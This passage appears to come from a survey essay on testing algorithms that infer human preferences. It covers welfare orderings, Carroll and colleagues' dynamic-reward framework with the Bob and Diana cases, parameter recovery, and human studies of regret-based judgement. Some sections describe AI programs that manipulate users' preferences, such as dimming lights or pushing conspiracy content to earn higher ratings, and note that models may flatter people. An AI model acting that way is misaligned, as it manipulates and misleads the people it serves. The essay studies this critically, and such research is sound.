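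On this account, an algorithm should return the process that turns contexts into choices and shouldn't rank a and b outside a context. The experimenter also shouldn't score the algorithm against a preference that supposedly existed before the question was asked, as Saracay and colleagues did in their shopping test.

Someone acting for such an agent would still have some guidance. Bernheim and Rangel analyse an agent that divides its budget between two goods, and whose weight on the second good depends on a number it has just heard. To give their model some figures, suppose that the agent has £10, that each good costs £1 a unit, and that its utility is

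$$\ln y + d \ln z$$

where y and z are the amounts of the two goods and d is the weight. If d can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, the agent spends between £3.33 and £6 on the second good, depending on the number. Their ordering treats every amount in this range as equally defensible and every amount outside it as a mistake. If d varied only from 0.9 to 1.1, the range would shrink to between £4.74 and £5.24. A small arbitrary influence therefore leaves only a little ambiguity about what to do for the agent.

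### Matching the account to the agent

The agent would make the same choices whether its evening ranking came from bad arithmetic, a false belief or a second genuine taste. An experimenter can build all three agents, and a single account is unlikely to suit them all. Purification fits the bad arithmetic and extrapolation fits the false belief, because in both cases the experimenter can see in the code what to correct. If both tastes are genuine, the specification gives no reason to favour either one, and Bernheim and Rangel's ordering contains everything that follows from the specification. Anyone who needs to choose between a and b must then supply weights for the two tastes and defend them.

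So an algorithm given only the choices shouldn't lose marks for leaving a and b unranked, whichever of the three agents made those choices. An algorithm that can also read the code or question the agent should do better on the first two agents.

### When whoever serves the agent can change it

So far, nobody has controlled how much of the agent's life is morning. Suppose a program books the agent's holidays and can also dim the lights, which puts the agent in its evening state. The 70% weight on the morning is then no longer fixed, because the program can change it. Using the utilities from the table, booking a in the morning and b in the evening is worth an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1 per booking, while keeping the lights dim and always booking b is worth 10. A program that maximised the agent's satisfaction at the moment of each booking would therefore keep the agent in its evening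 state permanently.

Carroll and colleagues model such cases with what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It consists of

$$\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ R_\theta \rangle$$

where S is the set of situations in the outside world, A the program's possible actions, and Θ the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each one has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition rule T gives the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the program's action. The program can therefore change the standard by which the person judges it.

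They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Their main example is Bob, whom a program can expose to conspiracy theories. Exposure makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and if the program does nothing, he returns to his natural state. He gives these rewards to the program's actions.

| Bob's state | Program does nothing | Program shows conspiracy theories |
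|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

What the program should do depends on whose evaluation counts at each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding this and treat each as a notion of alignment.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Recommendation for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | Show them |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Show them |
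| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Do nothing if he started natural, show them if he started influenced |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been at each step without the program | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step, but the program may not alter how his states develop | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, ignoring all later steps | Do nothing while he is natural, show them while he is influenced |
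| Privileged reward | Bob in one state that the designer chooses | Depends on the state chosen |
| ParetoUD | Bob in every state he could reach, none of which may find the result worse than doing nothing | Do nothing |

Showing Bob conspiracy theories at all three steps, starting from his natural state, earns a real-time reward of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing. Over two steps, it earns 0 compared with 20, so a program that planned only two steps ahead would leave him alone. The three-step total for showing him conspiracy theories is 300 under final reward, which uses the influenced Bob's evaluation of every step, and −300 under initial reward, which uses the natural Bob's.

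Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time approximately follow real-time reward. Training language models on people's judgements of finished answers is closer to final reward, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why models flatter people. They class both Yudkowsky's proposal and attempts to correct for biases such as hyperbolic discounting as privileged reward.

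Bob's case makes the cautious notions look best, but other examples count against some of them. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has always wanted to be a poet, although he would hate the life. His AI assistant can talk him into becoming one. Under both initial reward and natural shifts reward, it should do so, because the Derek who hasn't yet become a poet approves. Under final reward, the best plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop, presumably so that the ambitious Derek judges the outcome.

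Looking only one step ahead isn't reliably safe either. In another example, a program recommends content to a user who enjoys clickbait at first but later stops trusting the recommendations. A program that maximises only immediate reward would recommend the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead would mostly avoid it.

Diana's case is harder for the cautious notions. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her rewards are the same as Bob's, with "tired" in place of "natural" and "energised" in place of "influenced". Anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the other program should leave Bob alone can't get both results from a rule that uses only this mathematical structure. Under the constrained notion and ParetoUD,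 the programs leave both people alone.

A supporter of real-time reward could insist that Bob does gain from becoming a conspiracy theorist if the numbers are right. Carroll and colleagues reply that this conclusion requires his rewards to be comparable across states as well as additive over time. If the natural Bob knew how the program would add up the numbers, he could report a much larger penalty to protect himself. The influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers, and the escalation could continue indefinitely.

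Someone could also object that Bob and Diana look alike only because the model leaves out what makes an influence legitimate. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this. Their reward functions can't directly evaluate a move from one cognitive state to another, and they suggest adding meta-preferences about such moves. An experimenter could, for example, give the tired Diana a wish to become someone who exercises. But Carroll and colleagues expect it would be very hard to elicit everything relevant from real people.

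ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, also requires that no alternative be better for one cognitive state without being worse for another. For the holiday agent, it gives a result much like Bernheim and Rangel's. If the agent would get c without the program, always booking a and always booking b are both improvements according to its morning and evening states. Neither is better than the other according to both states, so ParetoUD allows either. But if the agent would have got a anyway, ParetoUD doesn't allow the program to switch it to b, because b is worse according to the morning state. The recommendation therefore depends on what happens when the program does nothing, which Carroll and colleagues admit can be hard to define in practice.

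They conclude that each of the eight notions either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in many cases. They assume that the program knows every reward function and how the person's states change, so better inference would not remove the problem. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count when preferences change.

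### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and co-authors argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that AI systems should aim at something other than satisfying preferences, partly because preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values. We can know that the holiday agent prefers a to b without knowing whether it finds a more restful, more beautiful or kinder to the people who live there.

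They also argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can compare them, and that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. If rest and adventure are incommensurable for the holiday agent, choosing a in the morning and b in the evening may not be a failure of any kind. Expected utility theory also allows bad preferences, since an agent that most wants to hurt others can satisfy all the theory's conditions.

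They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. For a program that books holidays, the standards might include explaining the options, asking the client to confirm an expensive booking at another time of day, and never dimming the lights to get a different answer. The program could meet these standards without knowing whether the client prefers a or b.

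*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) develops this argument for language models. It argues that when people compare two answers during training, they mostly judge which one better meets a standard for answers of that kind, rather than report what the eventual user wants. It adds that this evidence stays the same after developers collect it, so a model continues to follow old judgments while people and their circumstances change. If this is right, a simulated teacher whose answers express its own desires misrepresents the people who compare answers. The experimenter should instead write a standard into the teacher and check whether the algorithm recovers it.

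A defender of preferences can reply that role standards often refer to them. A good travel agent, for example, books what the client wants. If the offer ends tonight and the client can't be reached, the standard has to specify which earlier answer to follow, and the dispute over a and b returns. The people who negotiate the standard will also have their own preferences, which may conflict or change, and they will need some way to combine them. These replies show that standards can't entirely replace an account of what the client prefers. They don't defeat the proposal, though, because a program that can ask for confirmation will face the dispute less often.

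Another reply is that a reward function can encode any desired behaviour if it can depend on the whole history of events. Carroll and colleagues point this out, though they accept that reward functions may be a poor way to express norms. An experimenter could therefore represent compliance with a standard as a reward function and run the usual tests of inference on it. But a high score would then show that the algorithm had learned what the standard requires, which might differ from what the agent wants.

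## Do results on artificial agents carry over to people?

Psychologists who fit mathematical models to human choices also test their methods on simulated agents first. They call this parameter recovery, and it is limited in the same way as the tests described so far, since the simulated agents may not resemble people.

### What a passed test shows

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes a procedure in which a researcher simulates choices from a model with known parameters, fits the model to those choices, and compares the fitted parameters with the true ones.

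In their example, an agent chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines, which pay out 1 with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. It starts by valuing both at 0. After each play it adjusts its value Q for the machine it chose:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

Here r is the payout and α is the agent's learning rate, between 0 and 1. The agent picks machines by Boltzmann choice, with rationality constant β. Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 such agents with random values of α and β. The fitted values agreed fairly well with the true ones, but the estimates of both parameters were worse for agents whose β was below 1 or above 10.

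A high β is hard to estimate because the agent almost never picks the worse machine. Once it has learned that the machines are worth 0.2 and 0.8, it picks the worse one about 2.5 times in 1,000 if β is 10, and about 6 times in a million if β is 20. Agents with a β of 20 and 40 would make practically the same choices, so no fitting method could distinguish them. When β is close to 0, the choices are almost random whatever the agent has learned, so they reveal little about how it learns.

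If a method can't recover the parameters of simulated agents, its estimates for people can't be trusted, even if people work exactly as the model assumes. *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior to understand cognition* makes this point and adds that some of a model's parameters may be recoverable when others aren't. Wilson and Collins warn that the failure may instead come from a bug in the code, which they consider fairly likely, or from an experiment that collects too little information. Poor recovery doesn't matter if it occurs only at parameter values that real people don't have.

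An algorithm's success on artificial agents tells us less about people than its failure does. Wilson and Collins call such a test a best-case scenario, because the researcher fits the same model that generated the data, and the mind is probably much more complex than any model. Recovering the tea drinker's utility gap of 1 shows that the calculation works and that 1,000 choices are enough, but not that anyone chooses drinks that way. Tests with a mismatched agent, such as the teacher that misreports 10% of its answers, also show how much less accurate the estimates become when the model is wrong, but only for the faults that the experimenter thought to include.

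### Giving people a known goal

Researchers can assign real people a goal and so know what they are trying to achieve. Experimental economists do this with money. Vernon Smith set out the reasoning, known as induced value theory, in *Experimental economics* (1976). The paper's premise is that the decisions of suitably motivated people in a laboratory can help to develop and test theories of the whole economy.

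Suppose a participant can buy a token that is worthless outside the laboratory, and the experimenter promises to buy it back for £8. If she pays £6, she makes £2. The experimenter set the buy-back price and so knows that the token is worth £8 to her, assuming that she prefers more money to less and that the money outweighs her other motives, such as boredom, the fun of bidding or a wish to be fair to the other participants.

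Auctioning a token worth £8 instead of chocolate would remove much of the ambiguity in Armstrong's auction. If people bid £9 after hearing a high number and £7 after hearing a low one, neither their taste in chocolate nor the word "sweet" could explain the difference. The remaining explanations would be an anchoring bias and an enjoyment of naming numbers close to the one they heard. If the experimenter then raised the stakes so that a bad bid could cost £100, and the bids stayed just as far off, enjoyment would be a much less plausible explanation.

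In *All of P.'s Comments + Replies*, a collection of Alignment Forum posts, P. proposes a similar test for machine learning. People try to get the highest score in a video game that is new to them. They play badly enough that a program that merely copied them would also do badly. The algorithm receives a record of what they saw and did, with the scores removed, and then plays the game without seeing its own score. Its grade is the score it earns. If it infers the wrong goal, such as staying near the edge of the screen, it will lose points.

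P. also describes a harder version with two players, who see different things and may be friends or opponents. A program trained to imitate the first player replaces that person, and the algorithm plays as the second player, trying to raise the first player's score. The algorithm gets no recordings, so it has to work out the first player's goal during play. This version again uses an artificial agent, although one fitted to human behaviour. The imitator may reproduce a player's usual mistakes but respond quite unlike a person when the algorithm does something that no earlier partner did.

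Lawrence Chan replied that every paper on inverse reinforcement learning in video games already does something like the simpler version, at least with trained programs as the demonstrators. He added that two collections of human Atari play exist, and guessed that few people had used them because researchers had moved on to comparisons and language. Beth Barnes thought the benchmark was reasonable but wouldn't prioritize it, because she didn't expect advanced AI to have trouble learning human values.

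Many games have only one or two sensible goals, so an algorithm could do well just by assuming that players want to survive and collect points, as it could score 100% on Alice's poker by assuming that she wants money. An experimenter could prevent this by giving players different goals in the same game. If coins are worth 1 point to half the players and −1 to the others, the algorithm has to infer each player's group from how they play.

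### Do people judge by reward or by regret?

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested algorithms on simulated judges and then on people they had taught the reward function. They compared two models of how someone chooses between short clips of behaviour.

The first is the usual one, which Lee and colleagues also used for most of their simulated teachers. The judge applies Boltzmann choice to the total reward in each clip. In the second, the judge applies it to regret, and prefers the clip that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

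$$V(\text{start}) - \big[\text{total reward in the clip} + V(\text{end})\big]$$

where V is the total reward that a perfect planner would earn from that point on.

Suppose every step costs 1, and a van starts four steps from its destination.

| Clip | Total reward | V at the start | V at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the destination | −2 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −4 | −6 | 4 |

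A judge who looks only at total reward has no preference between these clips, while one who looks at regret picks the first about 98% of the time.

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited answers from a regret judge are always enough to identify the best policies, whereas answers based on total reward may not be. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a gamble either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. The gamble is the better action if the win is 11, but not if it is 9. A judge who always picks the higher total prefers a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss in both cases, so this judge's answers can't identify the better action. A regret judge's answers can, because that judge prefers both gambling clips to the safe one when the win is 11, and the safe one to both when it is 9.

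Another problem arises when a task can end early. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the total-reward judge's answers stay the same. But the van's reward for each step would change from −1 to 1, and its best policy would be never to arrive.

Knox and colleagues generated 100 small random delivery maps. On each map, simulated judges compared clips of three random moves. Some judges followed total reward and others followed regret, and each algorithm learned only from judges who matched its own assumption. The researchers then measured how much true reward a planner would earn using the learned reward function. Random movement scored 0, the best policy scored 1, and anything above 0.9 counted as near-optimal. The regret algorithm reached this level on more maps than the reward algorithm for every number of answers, whether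 or not the judges were noisy. The difference in scores was statistically significant at the 5% level in 86% of the comparisons between the two algorithms.

Because this was a parameter-recovery test, it showed only that algorithms could learn more from people if people judged by regret, not that people judge that way.

The researchers next recruited people online to judge clips of a delivery van on one 10 × 10 map. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move lost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, a coin added 1 and a roadblock subtracted 1. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars and described the goal as the best financial outcome for the van. Participants practised on teaching maps, drove the van twice on the real one, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. They could prefer either clip, answer "same" or say they couldn't tell.

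Knox and colleagues dropped the "can't tell" answers, along with the data of anyone who did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. They kept 1,812 answers from 50 people.

The table gives each model's average log loss on those answers. The last column converts that loss into the typical probability the model assigned to a person's answer.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
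|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Total reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicted people's answers better than total reward did, but the improvement was modest. Neither model could have predicted every answer, because some participants answered "same" and neither allows for that answer. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started, which is more direct evidence for regret.

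The researchers also divided the answers into equal batches and trained both algorithms on each batch. With batches of about 18 to 91 answers, the regret algorithm produced near-optimal policies more often. With batches of about 181 or more, both algorithms always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret algorithm's policies nearly always earned somewhat more.

So the ranking of the two algorithms carried over from simulated judges to people. The size of the advantage didn't, because on the human data the total-reward algorithm caught up to near-optimal performance once it had enough answers. The two stages differed in several ways that could explain this:

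- The simulated judges matched the algorithm that learned from them exactly, whereas the people matched neither.
- The simulated stage used 100 maps and the human stage used one.
- The simulated judges saw random clips. Knox and colleagues chose some of the human pairs specifically to help the total-reward algorithm, which had done worse than random movement without them.
- A simulated regret judge always knows the best route. The researchers designed the human task so that bad behaviour was easy to spot but the best route was hard to find.

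The last difference makes the result for regret more convincing, since the regret model did better even though people couldn't fully satisfy its assumption. But the participants had just received training in the rewards and the map. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or its outcome, and that training or the wording of the question can affect which one they judge. People who judge a robot they have never driven might rely more on what they see in the clip.

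Participants may also have had preferences of their own. Someone who hates the idea of hitting a sheep might answer as though the penalty were 200 instead of 50. The comprehension filter, which removed people who cared too little about sheep, wouldn't have caught this. An algorithm that correctly inferred such a person's aversion would have scored worse for it.

### Using human judgement as the standard

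Assigning goals doesn't help test inferences about preferences people already have. Researchers can instead compare an algorithm's inferences with those of human observers, as Evans and colleagues did with walks to the café and the donut shop. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011) designed a more detailed task for this comparison in *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning*. Participants see many choices made by other people and sort them by how strongly each suggests that the chooser likes a particular item.

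If somebody chooses a bag holding only a toffee over a bag of four other sweets, that is strong evidence that they like toffee. It would be much weaker evidence if the toffee came with three other sweets and the alternative was a single mint. Human participants can rank such choices by how strongly each suggests a liking for toffee, and an algorithm is scored on how closely its ranking matches theirs. A full ranking can distinguish between algorithms that would all agree about which item a chooser prefers.

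Jern and colleagues used the task to compare two theories of how people infer preferences. In the first, people work backwards from a model of decision-making, as inverse reinforcement learning does. In the second, they combine surface features of the choice, such as how many items the chooser gave up. The data supported the first theory. In a later experiment, reported in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017), participants ranked 47 choices, and their inferences again agreed with the predictions of a model that worked backwards.

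These results describe the observers rather than the choosers, so an algorithm could match the observers perfectly and still repeat their mistakes about what the choosers wanted. But if Armstrong and Mindermann are right that inferring preferences requires assumptions that people share, a task like this can test whether an algorithm incorporates those assumptions. It would be most useful where people largely agree, and it can't resolve cases where they disagree, such as Wei Dai's agent.

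### How well do simulated judges match individuals?

Simulated users are useful substitutes for people only if they answer as people would. Saracay and colleagues' small study of real shoppers supported their general account of how people shop, but it didn't test whether a language model can answer as a particular shopper would.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on individual judges. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. They could prefer either answer or choose "neutral". Each topic had 21 annotators, ten of whom judged both topics, and each annotator made 100 judgements per topic, for a total of 4,200. A language model then received up to eight examples of one person's judgements and predicted that person's answers to 60 other comparisons.

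The researchers tested four language models, all more than a year old when the study appeared in July 2026. They compared each with a version that received no information about the annotator. Personal examples improved accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points, or about six more correct predictions out of 60. The most useful addition was a transcript of the annotator explaining the judgements afterwards. Records of where the annotator clicked and how long they spent reading often made the predictions worse.

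Some people were consistently harder to simulate than others. The models did worse on annotators who disagreed with the majority and, most clearly for helpfulness, on those who often chose "neutral". This matters for tests of preference inference because an algorithm that has learned what most people like will already do reasonably well on a typical person. Inference is most needed for people with unusual or weak preferences, and simulations of those people are the least reliable. He and colleagues also drew each set of examples only once, so some differences between conditions may reflect which examples the models received.

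Experimenters could use the same design to check a simulated user before relying on it. They would build the simulated user from some of a real person's answers and test whether it predicts the rest. This would show whether the simulated user behaves like that person, but not whether its written profile correctly describes what the person wants.

### Is an assigned goal too simple?

People told to score in a game have one clear goal. Outside the laboratory, people may want several incompatible things, change their minds, or not know what they want until they see it. Critics can reasonably object that experiments with assigned goals leave out most of what makes human preferences hard to infer. An algorithm that inferred the goal correctly in every such experiment could still misjudge what a person choosing a career wants.

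The best answer is that assigned goals test a different but essential part of the problem, which is handling real human mistakes. Human players forget things, plan badly and misjudge risks without an experimenter designing those errors. If an algorithm can't infer a one-sentence goal despite them, there is little reason to trust it to infer a vaguer one.

Experimenters can also assign goals that conflict. They could pay a van driver for coins in some rounds and for deliveries in others, without telling the algorithm which rounds are which. They could also hide the payment rule from the driver, who would then have to discover what earns money. Two participants could act out Wei Dai's agent, with one steering the van and the other deciding what the driver gets paid for. The second participant's payment would depend on a fixed rule.

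The experimenter would then know both participants' goals and could score an algorithm on recovering each one from the van's movements. But the experimenter couldn't tell from the payments whether the van as a whole was pursuing the driver's goal or the other participant's. Someone torn between rest and adventure has the same conflict without any payment rule, and an experimenter can't look up the right answer for that person either.
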